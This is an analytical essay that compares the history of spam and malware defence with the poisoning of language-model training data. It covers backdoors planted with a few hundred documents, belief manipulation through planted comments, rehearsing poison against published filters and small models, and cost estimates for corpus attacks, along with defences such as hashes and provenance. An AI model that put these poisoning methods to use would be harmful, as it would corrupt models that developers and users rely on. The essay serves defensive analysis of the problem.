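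The first two rows come from *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011). The researchers infiltrated four services that criminals paid to install malware on other people's computers. In six months they downloaded over a million files, but only 9,153 were distinct, and many of those were the same program in a new disguise. Of the ten most common malware families they tracked, five, including the spam botnet Rustock, changed their disguise at least about every two days. Another service, Zlob, made a new disguise for every request, so 27 requests in a row produced 27 different files.

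Criminals changed the disguise at these intervals, which may be more often than antivirus makers forced them to. The services also kept changing their web addresses to get around blacklists. A botnet owner who lost machines to a blacklist or a shutdown could buy access to thousands more.

Repacking does not change what a program does. Caballero and colleagues wrote their own signatures for the network traffic the malware sent. Those based on August's malware matched 92% of downloads that month, 86% in September and 77% in October. Nobody was trying to evade these signatures, so their match rate might have fallen faster in a commercial product.

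Attackers began to abandon Office macros before Microsoft's main block reached most users. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an old type of Excel macro, and in February 2022 that it would block the more common VBA type in files from the internet. The VBA block reached users of a preview version in April and began to reach ordinary users in late July, according to The Stack (2022). *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the security company Proofpoint, reports that campaigns with macro attachments had fallen by about 66% by June. Campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022, according to Computer Weekly.

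Over the same period, campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files (files that hold other files) rose by nearly 175%. Containers let attackers get around the new rule. Office blocks macros in files that Windows has marked as coming from the internet, but Windows marked the container and not the document inside it.

Attackers then kept experimenting. CyberScoop reports that one group, which had relied almost entirely on macros, tried as many as six methods in one month. Other groups copied a successful technique within weeks or months, according to Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way*, but no method became standard. By 2023 macros barely appeared in Proofpoint's data, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Attackers adapted quickly, but they had to switch methods because Microsoft had largely shut off macros as a way in, as it had with AutoRun.

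### How malware classifiers age

A malware classifier gets worse over time even if nobody targets it, because both malicious and honest programs change. Researchers usually measure this with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that catches half of all malware and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

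Many early studies mixed apps from different years, so a classifier could train on malware from 2016 and be tested on malware from 2014. This hid the effect of ageing. *TESSERACT* (2018) retested three Android classifiers in date order, training them on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from the next two years. Two of them, which had scored 0.91 and 0.83 on mixed data, dropped to 0.58 and 0.32. The third scored 0.64 in the date-ordered test.

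The scores in date order are averages over 24 months, calculated as:

AUT = [sum of (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁) / 2 over successive months] / (*N* − 1)

AUT stands for "area under time", *f*ₖ is the F1 score in month *k*, and *N* is the number of months. If a classifier scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, its AUT is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed the decline for longer, using about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014. Scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and to between 0.42 and 0.48 on later ones, though results varied widely from year to year. The classifier that did best at the start went from missing 1.7% of malware to missing 64% in the last period. Its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so users would have had fewer false alarms to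 complain about even as it missed more malware.

Attackers caused only part of this decline, because new versions of Android and changes in how honest developers write apps also affect the scores. Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier work, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently.

Windows malware seems to have changed more slowly. In *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), a classifier that examined files without running them scored 0.975 at first and 0.91 a year later. A filter for poisoned text would probably get worse too as attackers changed their wording. But a developer can collect pages now and wait until next year to filter them with a better tool, whereas antivirus software has to judge a file before the user opens it.

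### Why feedback sets the pace

Spammers can test a message on their own accounts within minutes, and malware writers can test files in a similar way. Caballero and colleagues found that installation services checked their own programs against antivirus software before releasing them. The services told clients to avoid free online scanners, which often pass samples to antivirus makers. Still, Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware writers often submit early versions to public tools such as VirusTotal, then change the code until no product detects it.

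An attacker who must wait *L* days for each result can make at most 365 / *L* successive attempts a year. That limit is more than 50,000 attempts if each result takes ten minutes, and one if it takes nine months.

Suppose an attacker plants comments praising Citroën and, months later, a new model shows no preference for the brand. The attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the comments, a filter removed them, there were too few of them, or fine-tuning erased their effect.

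Even a successful attacker may find it hard to tell that the poisoning worked. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the largest fine-tuned model preferred the attacker's choice in 54.0% of comparisons after the heaviest poisoning, and in 51.3% without any. An outsider would see only the 54.0%, with no clean copy of the model to compare it with. A backdoor is easier to check, because the attacker can enter the trigger and see what happens, but the attacker has to wait just as long to do so.

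### Can fixed poison beat every later defence?

A poisoner can edit a live page at any time but can't change the copy that a crawler has saved. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes one kind of poisoning futile. The paper stud ­ies Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people use to make barely visible changes to their photos before posting them. A facial recognition model trained on the altered photos is supposed to learn the wrong features and fail to recognise those people in ordinary photos. Here the poisoners are people protecting their privacy, and the defender is the company collecting their photos.

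Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

1. A person alters a photo and posts it. The company saves a copy, which the person can no longer change.
2. The company chooses its training method afterwards. It can study the public tool, while the person usually can't test the company's model.
3. If the method fails, the company can keep the photo and try a better method later.
4. The alteration must therefore defeat every method the company ever tries, while the company needs only one that works.

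In tests on photos of celebrities, an ordinary face recognition model misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and people who used tools to alter their photos 55% to 77% of the time. After training on other people's photos altered with the same tools, the model recognised protected people as easily as anyone else. A separate detector found altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

Waiting for a newer model also worked. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a recognition model released in March 2021. An update to Fawkes worked against some other models, but it could not protect photos that people had already posted. The new version alone completely fooled one model, but when half of a person's photos used the old version and half used the new one, that model made errors only 6% of the time.

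Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there is no arms race here, because a company that can handle old photos can ignore new ones until it finds a defence for those too. They point out that evasion favours the attacker, who can adapt to a filter the defender has already chosen. Email spammers have that advantage, which helps explain why content filters alone never stopped them.

The argument applies only partly to language models. A person's face changes slowly, so a company can rely on photos from before the tools existed. A language model, however, needs recent text to learn about recent events. Fawkes was also public, but most people planting a backdoor would keep their method secret.

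The most important difference is that a Fawkes user loses if any later model recognises them, while someone planting a backdoor needs to fool only one widely used model. A filter invented a year after that model's release doesn't change the copies already in use.

### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed

Artists have tested the argument. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that an image-generating model misreads its style and can't imitate the artist. Nightshade is more aggressive and is designed to corrupt what the model learns. For example, a picture captioned "rose" might look like a rose to people but like a cactus to the model. According to the LightShed project's website, people have downloaded the two tools a combined 8.8 million times.

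Glaze came out in March 2023, and the paper that introduced it, *Glaze* (2023), acknowledged that making it "future-proof" would be difficult. In tests, it resisted attempts to smooth away the changes it makes to pictures. But Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that just using a different fine-tuning script weakened the protection. Adding random noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an ordinary AI upscaler weakened it even more. These techniques already existed when Glaze came out, so a forger could have used them immediately.

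Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protected against the specific attacks that Hönig and colleagues had described. About three months after Hönig and colleagues published, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results from a removal method trained on pictures protected by version 2.1. Artists can protect new work with an updated tool, but pictures already copied keep the old protection.

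*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used the public tools to produce protected pictures, then trained a system to recognise the changes the tools make. The system detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, with no false alarms on clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed suppresses the picture's subject and amplifies the pattern of changes. It then estimates the changes and subtracts them from the picture.

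By 2026 attackers no longer needed a specialised system. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary image models prompts such as "Denoise this image". This removed six kinds of protection and worked better than LightShed in a comparison on images protected with Mist, a similar tool. Larger and more advanced models removed more of the protection. The method also easily removed protections the researchers had designed to withstand it.

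Nightshade can achieve one of its aims, keeping an artist's work out of training, even when a developer detects it. *Nightshade* (2023) points out that a developer who discards every protected picture is doing what the artist wanted. If the developer cleans the pictures instead, the artist loses that benefit, unless cleaning costs more than the pictures are worth.

The results for images support Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, but the same approach may not work on text. Glaze's changes are separate from what a person sees in the picture, so a model can remove them and keep the picture. Models should also improve at removing meaningless additions to text, such as random triggers. But planted claims about Citroën would mostly survive, as they did when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite them.

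### How attackers can shorten the wait

Attackers can do much of their testing privately. Graf and colleagues note that open projects such as Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb disclose their data sources and publish their filtering tools. An attacker can run those tools on a draft comment almost as quickly as a spammer can send a test message.

Attackers can also test their poison by training a model on it. Graf and colleagues' largest training run, for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips. An attacker with similar equipment could learn within a day whether a batch of comments changes a small model's preferences.

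However, an attack that succeeds in rehearsal on a small model may not succeed on a large one, since Hu and colleagues' results varied erratically with model size and the amount of poison. Developers may also use unpublished filters, and even feedback from a known filter helped little in Graf and colleagues' test.

More frequent model releases also shorten attackers' wait for results, but only if developers train the new models on recently collected pages. If a developer just fine-tunes an existing model again, attackers can't learn from the release whether the pages they planted since pretraining had any effect.

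Someone who supplies fine-tuning data can get useful feedback much sooner. Before delivering a poisoned dataset, they can fine-tune a public model on it and check whether the backdoor works and how visible it is. Someone who submits ratings to a frequently updated model may not even need this test, because they can see the result after the next update, much as spammers who cast false votes can.

### How AI changes the pace

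Attackers can use a language model to vary planted comments as easily as spam, but the model can't make a crawler visit a page sooner or a developer start training earlier. AI therefore speeds up evasion, where attackers see results quickly, more than it speeds up attacks on pretraining.

AI also speeds up defence. Saul and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro read records of what 4,307 malicious programs did when they ran in an isolated computer. It wrote 13,998 detection rules. The researchers discarded any that were faulty or matched even one of 7,006 harmless programs, which left 8,648. Writing that many by hand would have taken analysts a very long time.

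The checking was essential because Gemini wrongly called 8.8% of the harmless programs malicious when it judged 1,000 programs directly. The complete system, Trident, combines the rules with Gemini's judgement and a conventional classifier. Its false positive rate averaged 0.03%, and its F1 score was still 0.975 after a year without retraining. It caught 96.4% of malware, slightly more than the 95.8% caught by a conventional classifier that the researchers updated every month.

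This may be too optimistic about new malware. The programs dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini may have learned about some of them from published reports. The malware writers also had no chance to test their programs against Trident. Still, changing what malware does is harder than changing how its file looks, so rules based on behaviour should last longer.

A corpus builder could use AI the same way, by having a model propose filters and testing each one on text known to be clean. But rules for poison would be harder to write, because planted text has no effect that a developer can observe until a model has trained on it.

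### Who has the timing advantage?

In pretraining, developers have the advantage until training begins, because they choose their filters after the attacker has committed to the text. The advantage lasts longer for old text. When Meituan built its corpus from twelve years of Common Crawl, a page planted in the first year had to pass filters written after it went online.

Developers have to make use of this time. If they reuse published filters unchanged, the attacker can test against those filters in advance, and developers lose the advantage of moving second. Waiting longer between collecting a page and training on it gives other people a chance to expose a campaign such as Poison Fountain, but leaves the model less up to date. A developer could compromise by training on recent text only if it comes from sources with a good record, and holding back recent comments from strangers.

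The delay helps most against poison that follows a recognisable pattern, such as repeated triggers or random text. It helps less against claims in ordinary prose, because even a better classifier may not be able to tell a paid opinion from an honest one.

Attackers gain the advantage once a poisoned model is in use. Microsoft fixed its antivirus signatures within hours, but a developer can't repair a model that quickly, and the attacker can keep using the backdoor in the meantime without changing anything. Attackers also have the advantage in fine-tuning if a developer accepts contributions from strangers, updates the model often, and doesn't limit what each account can contribute.

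## What does each side pay?

Spamming and poisoning are both cheap, but spammers have to sell something. Their need for income limited which campaigns were worth running, and it made the banks that handled their payments a weak point that defenders could target. Someone who poisons training data may not need any income. Planting a few hundred comments in a corpus could cost less than $100 if no one filters for them.

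### What a spam campaign earned

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a working botnet called Storm to measure how many people buy from spam. Storm's operators passed message templates and address lists through intermediary machines to the hijacked computers that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm then used as intermediaries, and changed the links in the spam as the instructions went through.

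Anyone who clicked on an advertisement for Storm's online pharmacy therefore reached the researchers' copy of the site. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but they got an error when they tried to pay. Storm would have sent the same messages to the same people without the researchers' involvement.

| Stage, over 26 days | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to an address | 347.6 million | – |
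| Messages that mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.27% |

Most of the messages that servers accepted probably went to spam folders. When the researchers had Storm send spam to their own test accounts, about one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection, so a large share of the pharmacy's customers may have come from those domains.

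The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88 in total, and a spammer would typically have kept 40% to 50% of that as commission. Hiring a botnet cost a little under $80 per million messages, so this campaign would have cost more than $25,000 at the retail price. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's own operators were behind it, because the pharmacy spam went to the same mix of addresses as the spam that spread Storm itself. If so, they would have paid for a few good programmers but not for each message.

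The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. If the rest produced sales at the same rate, the pharmacy spam would have brought in about $3.5 million a year before commissions. That estimate is very rough because it is based on 28 sales, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns.

Rao and Reiley's 2012 study put the break-even point for spam at one sale per 8.3 million messages. Storm made one sale per 12.4 million messages sent, or one per 3 million that mail servers accepted, so it beat the break-even rate only if you count just the accepted messages. With a commission of $50, that break-even rate covers sending costs of only about $6 per million messages. A spammer with such a thin margin is vulnerable to better filters, because blocking half of the messages that still get through halves the income but leaves the programmers' wages unchanged.

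Storm also sent spam to trick people into installing the botnet's software. About one message in 265,000 succeeded in one campaign and one in 178,000 in another, roughly 50 to 70 times the pharmacy's rate. But each success was worth much less. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) gives a price of about $200 for access to 1,000 hijacked computers in Western countries and $5 to $10 for 1,000 in Asia. At the Western price, infections would have earned about $1 per million messages, compared with about $4 in pharmacy commissions. This comparison is approximate because the access prices are from a few years later.

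### What defenders pay

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers about $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised earned about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar that spam brought in. The loss includes the time people spent dealing with unwanted messages, and spammers had no reason to care about wasting it.

Filtering itself was cheap. Rao and Reiley put Yahoo's cost at about $0.10 per user a year, which would come to $100 million for a billion mailboxes. This supports the view that email passes the cost test, but the figure comes from one company and is more than a decade old. Since then, computing has become cheaper and filters more elaborate. Nobody seems to have repeated the full calculation for spam, and the malware prices above are just as old.

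A language model developer pays for each document it filters, whether or not anyone is attacking. A common approximation is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while running a trained model takes about two. Suppose a developer uses a 1-billion-parameter filter to choose data for a 100-billion-parameter model. If the filter processes only the text used for training, it uses about 0.3% as much computation as the training run. If it has to process ten times as much text because most of the crawl is later discarded, the figure is about 3%.

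*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured how long a defence for labelled pictures takes. Computing an embedding for every picture took 8.2% as long as training one model when the embedding model was small, and 35.3% when it was larger. The developer computes the embeddings once per dataset and can reuse them to look for several kinds of attack. Retraining whenever poisoning is suspected takes a full training run each time and doesn't identify the bad examples. These percentages don't transfer directly to language models, since the training run in the comparison took less than an hour.

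### The banks behind spam

Spammers could quickly replace almost everything they used except their banks. A domain name cost less than $1 in bulk and a rented server as little as $30 a month. But a shop that takes cards needs an acquiring bank, which collects the money from customers' banks and pays it to the merchant. Few acquiring banks would knowingly deal with illegal pharmacies, and opening an account took days or weeks.

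Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and followed them to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They bought products to find out which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, weighted by spam volume. The researchers could not buy from every site, so they assumed that all sites in the same brand or sales programme used the same bank, and their purchases largely confirmed this.

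Brand owners soon began to exploit this bottleneck. An investigator would buy a fake product, the card network would identify the acquiring bank from the payment, and the brand owner would complain. The bank then had to act or risk a fine. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years and found that, with few exceptions, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

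Accounts also closed for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared 48 accounts that had received complaints with 185 that had not. The table shows where customers' payments went after each account fell out of use.

| What happened next | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| The seller used another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

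Most complaints forced sellers to change banks but didn't put them out of business. The investigator's purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while changing banks was expensive for the seller. Banks often held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller who lost an account could also lose that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

Complaints worked best against pirated software, where one large manufacturer pursued every programme and every new account. Of the 16 software accounts that received complaints, 6 had no successful purchases afterwards, compared with 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts. At least two software programmes survived by removing the manufacturer's products from their shops, since only a brand's owner could complain about it, although a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote in late 2011 that all such programmes had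 closed.

Pharmacies found several ways to resist. To screen out investigators, some phoned new customers or asked for identification before taking payment. That also drove away real buyers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others replaced brand names with generic ones, or disguised the payments. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct business code, but by 2012 about 70% carried the wrong one, such as the code for groceries. McCoy's later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, describes payment processors sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

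Pressure on payments seems to have achieved more per dollar than most attempts to block the messages. This is consistent with the sharp fall in spam after Spamit closed in 2010. Spammers could change addresses and rewrite messages without losing much, but they couldn't easily do without a way to collect money from ordinary shoppers. Programmes that tried PayPal or Bitcoin had little success at the time.

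Poisoners don't obviously depend on payments that investigators could trace. Someone has to pay an agency to plant praise for Citroën, but the payment could look like any other marketing fee. A criminal who uses a backdoor to steal data might later need to sell it or collect a ransom, and investigators could follow that money, but someone spreading propaganda doesn't have to collect any.

### What would it cost to poison a corpus?

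A simple model gives the expected cost of getting enough planted documents into a corpus:

Expected cost = *c* × *n* / (*p* × (1 − *r*))

*c* is the cost of each attempt, and *n* is the number of documents needed. The inclusion probability *p* is the chance that an attempt gets through the ordinary pipeline, before any filter built to find poison, and *r* is that filter's recall. The formula divides by the chances of getting past the pipeline and the filter because the attacker also pays for failed attempts.

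Assume that each attempt costs one cent, including software, accounts and any CAPTCHA solving. That is a guess, but the results change in proportion to it, so at five cents every figure below would be five times higher. For *p*, take 3.94%, which follows from the survival rates measured for pages with comment sections. To place 250 documents without facing a dedicated filter, an attacker would then expect to pay:

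$0.01 × 250 / 0.0394 ≈ $63

| Documents needed | No poison filter | 90% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $63 | $630 | $6,300 |
| 8,400 | $2,100 | $21,000 | $210,000 |
| 500,000 | $130,000 | $1.3 million | $13 million |

The first row uses the smallest number of documents that reliably planted a gibberish backdoor. Comments are much shorter than those documents, so the second row uses enough comments to match their total text. The third row uses roughly the dose that made an agent run an attacker's command in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

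Paying these prices would not guarantee a working attack. The estimates are based on the assumptions that the attacker's text survives at the same rate as readable comments, which is doubtful for gibberish, and that larger models respond as the experimental ones did. The attacker would also need many suitable pages, because at this survival rate, placing 500,000 documents would take nearly 13 million attempts.

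As a filter's recall improves, the number of poisoned documents an attacker must submit rises slowly at first and then very steeply. A filter with 50% recall only doubles the number, while improving recall from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten, because the filter then lets through a tenth as many poisoned documents. The best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's tests, with 38.8% recall, would add about 63%.

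If each document has an independent chance of getting through, an attacker needs only about 11% more attempts to be 95% sure of placing 250 documents than to place 250 on average. But planted comments often resemble each other, so a filter may remove all of a campaign's comments or none, depending on whether it recognises their wording. In that case, 90% recall could mean that nine campaigns in ten fail completely and the tenth gets every comment through. An attacker could reduce the risk of complete failure by mixing several styles, and a developer who finds one planted comment could search for the rest.

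The model also leaves out the cost of preparing the attack. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that choosing the most effective examples for a fine-tuning attack took about 76 hours on a graphics processor for one small benchmark. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $230, more than the 250 comments would cost without a filter. The paper also warns that researchers often test defences against randomly chosen poison, which can make the defences look much better than they are. If a developer measures recall that way, the true *r* could be lower, which would make the attack cheaper.

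A language with little text online may be much cheaper to attack. Graf and colleagues note that the available text in such a language may be easier to saturate. If an attack requires 0.1% of the documents and the corpus has only a million in that language, the attacker needs 1,000, which would cost about $250 at the same survival rate. In a corpus as large as Beam's, 0.1% is about 120 million short documents, which would cost about $30 million. The $250 estimate is especially uncertain because the survival rates come from filters for English text. The difference in cost shrinks if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

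One set of planted comments can also affect several developers, because many of them start from the same Common Crawl archive. The attacker only has to plant the comments once, while each developer has to filter its own corpus. Developers could reduce this repeated work by sharing filters or lists of known poison, as antivirus makers share samples.

### When a few misses are enough

If a mail provider cuts a person's spam from four messages a day to two, that person wastes about half as much time on it. The provider can therefore improve its filter gradually and see a benefit at each step.

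A backdoor tends to work only once the training data contains enough poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 were too few to be useful to the attacker, but 250 were enough. Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned documents into a corpus. A filter that removes half of them leaves 500, which may still be enough for a fully working backdoor. If only 200 had got in, the same filter would leave 100 and might prevent the attack.

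A developer doesn't know how many planted documents are in its training data, so it can't tell whether catching another 10% of them would make any difference. That makes it hard to decide how much to spend on filtering. A mail provider, by contrast, can measure the spam that users report and estimate what a better filter would save.

Belief manipulation is more like ordinary spam in this respect. In Graf and colleagues' pretraining experiments, more planted praise generally produced a larger shift, so removing part of it should usually help. How much it helps is uncertain because the shift wasn't proportional to the amount of praise. In the largest model before fine-tuning, a hundred times as much poison produced less than twice the shift.

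### Attackers who don't need a profit

A commercial poisoner should attack only if the expected income exceeds the cost:

*q* × *V* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the attack works, *V* is what success is worth and *C* is the cost. If a campaign costs $6,300 and has a one in ten chance of working, success must be worth more than $63,000 for the attack to be profitable. A cost that high might deter someone advertising garden tools, but it may do little to deter a criminal who could steal from companies through a backdoored agent.

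A government or an activist only has to be able to afford the attack. Even $210,000 is a small sum for a state that already pays for propaganda. The Pravda network, if the suspicions about it are right, fits this pattern, since websites with few human readers make little sense as an advertising business. A higher price can still make such an attacker target fewer models or languages. States may also worry about being caught, though an anonymous comment leaves investigators little evidence.

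Volunteers weaken the effect of cost even further. Supporters of Poison Fountain can serve poisoned code from their own websites, so the organisers don't pay for each page. In the model, *c* is then close to zero, and multiplying it by 100 still gives a small number. A filter can still reduce how much poison reaches the corpus, but defenders can't rely on the organisers running out of money. The organisers are limited instead by how many websites they can recruit and how many pages crawlers collect from each.

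Some email attackers don't depend on sales, such as spies who send phishing messages to officials. Email providers haven't made phishing too expensive for them, so the success against bulk spam is a poor guide to what would happen if states made a serious effort to poison training data.

### Does more spending favour attack or defence?

Both sides may spend more as language models become more valuable. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and searches for software flaws. In both models, when the attacker and defender increased their investments together, the growth favoured the attacker at first and the defender later.

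The model of software flaws is the simpler one. A program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each searching at random. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is:

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

When attacker and defender both spend more on finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds the same number, independently and at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable flaws. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 at 90 and to zero at 100, as the defender finds the flaws that remain.

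Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers one route can stop nearly all attacks along it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- An attack fails overall if it fails on every route, and a breakthrough on one route is enough to do some damage.

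Some ways of poisoning a corpus seem to meet these conditions. One is buying lapsed domains, which a publisher can counter by attaching a hash to each file and rejecting any that have changed. Changing when Wikipedia snapshots are taken could prevent another. If the number of such weaknesses is limited and developers fix them faster than new ones appear, more investment should eventually favour defence.

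Comments in ordinary prose fail the first condition, because developers can't reliably tell planted opinions from honest ones. Discarding all comments would stop this attack, but attackers could move to reviews or whole articles. If developers discarded those too, they would eventually be discarding most of what people write.

Filtering these texts may be closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile defence, in which each interceptor can miss. The expected number of hits is:

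*S* = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

The attacker launches *A* missiles and the defender launches *D* interceptors. *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits. If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 1, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 5 hits, and 100 against 100 produce 50. Growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker because the defender can't launch enough interceptors to cover the whole sky.

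A developer can reuse a poison filter on every document, unlike an interceptor, so extra poison adds almost nothing to the cost of defence. Suppose an attacker doubles the number of planted documents and the developer responds by adding a second filter. If both filters have recall *r* and make independent mistakes, the number of planted documents that get through changes from *A*(1 − *r*) to 2*A*(1 − *r*)², where *A* is the original number planted. This is a reduction only if recall is above 50%. If *A* is 1,000, the number falls from 100 to 20 with 90% recall, but rises from 700 to 980 with 30% recall.

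It is optimistic to assume that filters make mistakes independently. Two filters trained on similar examples may both accept the same well-written poisoned comment, in which case the second adds cost but little protection. The money could be better spent on a different kind of check, such as a record of who posted the comment.

AI could help both sides search for weaknesses in a data pipeline. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same software flaws, because defenders can fix the flaws attackers would have used. If developers and attackers search the pipeline with similar AI models, their discoveries may overlap too. Developers would still have to fix what they find before the next training run.

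## Which lasting defences have a counterpart for training data?

Every defence that lasted against spam and malware has some counterpart for training data. The most promising counterparts limit what a stranger's text can reach. Developers have much less that compares with the shared blacklists and overnight fixes of email and antivirus companies.

| Defence that lasted | Counterpart for training data | State in 2026 |
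|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Hashes, signed datasets, provenance records | Some image collections publish hashes; most web text has no record of its author |
| Address reputation | Source reputation, licensed data, caps on each source | Blocklists are in use, but a good reputation is easy to borrow |
| Limits on unknown programs | Comment stripping, delayed snapshots, restricted agents | Widely recommended, little tested against poison |
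| Shared blacklists and samples | Shared reports of poisoned pages | No well-known exchange |
| Fast updates | Retraining, model repair, rollback | Slow or unreliable unless the developer knows the trigger |

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Suppose a publisher lists the rose-pruning article in a dataset and records its hash beside the address. A year later, the domain has a new owner, who has replaced the article with praise for Citroën. A developer who downloads the page computes its hash, sees that it doesn't match the recorded one and discards the page. The new owner can't get past this check by writing better text, because it is practically impossible to find a different text with the same hash. NIST's classification of attacks (Vassilev et al., 2025) describes this hash comparison as a basic integrity check.

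A hash shows only that a page has not changed since the publisher listed it. If a stranger had already praised Citroën in a comment under the article, the hash would cover that comment too, and the poisoned page would pass every later check. A looser fingerprint could still match after a small, legitimate change such as a spelling correction, but an attacker could then design a poisoned item to match it.

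Text from Common Crawl is less exposed to swapped pages because the archive stores the pages, not just their addresses. Developers can still use hashes to check that nobody altered the archive's copy in transit.

A digital signature adds the identity of whoever vouches for the data. The most detailed official advice is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies recommend that publishers sign their original data and that anyone who later changes it sign the new version. They also recommend an append-only record of changes. One common way to build such a record is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

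*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the resulting hash. If someone edits an old entry, every later hash changes, so anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash can detect the edit.

*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that developers put the hashes of their datasets in a public log before training starts, so that they can't change the record afterwards. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a model learned from an approved dataset. The proof reveals neither the data nor the model's parameters, and it avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to prove every training step.

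These methods would help most after someone finds poison in a dataset, because customers could then work out which models were trained on it. They can't show that the approved dataset was clean. The ChainDrop worm's npm packages also had accurate provenance, even though they were malicious.

Web text also lacks most of the authentication that email has, since comments rarely come with proof of who wrote them. The agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, but acknowledge that these don't show whether the content is true.

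### Source reputation, licences and caps

A mail provider can judge an address by how much spam it has sent. A corpus builder could score domains by how much poison they have supplied, but developers so rarely identify poison that the score would mostly measure ordinary quality.

Attackers can also get a good reputation without earning it, by buying a respected site's lapsed domain or commenting for free on a respected blog. A corpus builder could guard against bought domains by checking registration records, keeping pages crawled before the domain changed hands and treating later pages as the work of a new site. This wouldn't expose a hijacked account, or a publisher that rents out part of its site.

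The NSA guidance calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommends consensus instead. For example, a developer might accept a picture's caption only if many websites use it, so an attacker would have to poison many sites. But the Pravda network already publishes the same articles on a large group of sites. The developer would have to count independent sources, and owners can hide that they control several sites. Consensus also excludes anything that only one person has written down, such as the rose blogger's notes on her own garden.

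Licensed data comes from a named supplier under a contract, so a stranger can't alter it by buying a lapsed domain. Developers also have legal reasons to buy licences. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that undisclosed training data has led to intellectual property disputes. But a licence doesn't guarantee clean text. A newspaper's archive may include readers' comments and paid articles, which the developer would need to exclude in the contract or remove later.

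Caps limit how much any one source can contribute. A cap set as a percentage does little against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents. In a corpus of a billion documents, a cap of 0.01% would allow 100,000 documents from one site, 400 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor.

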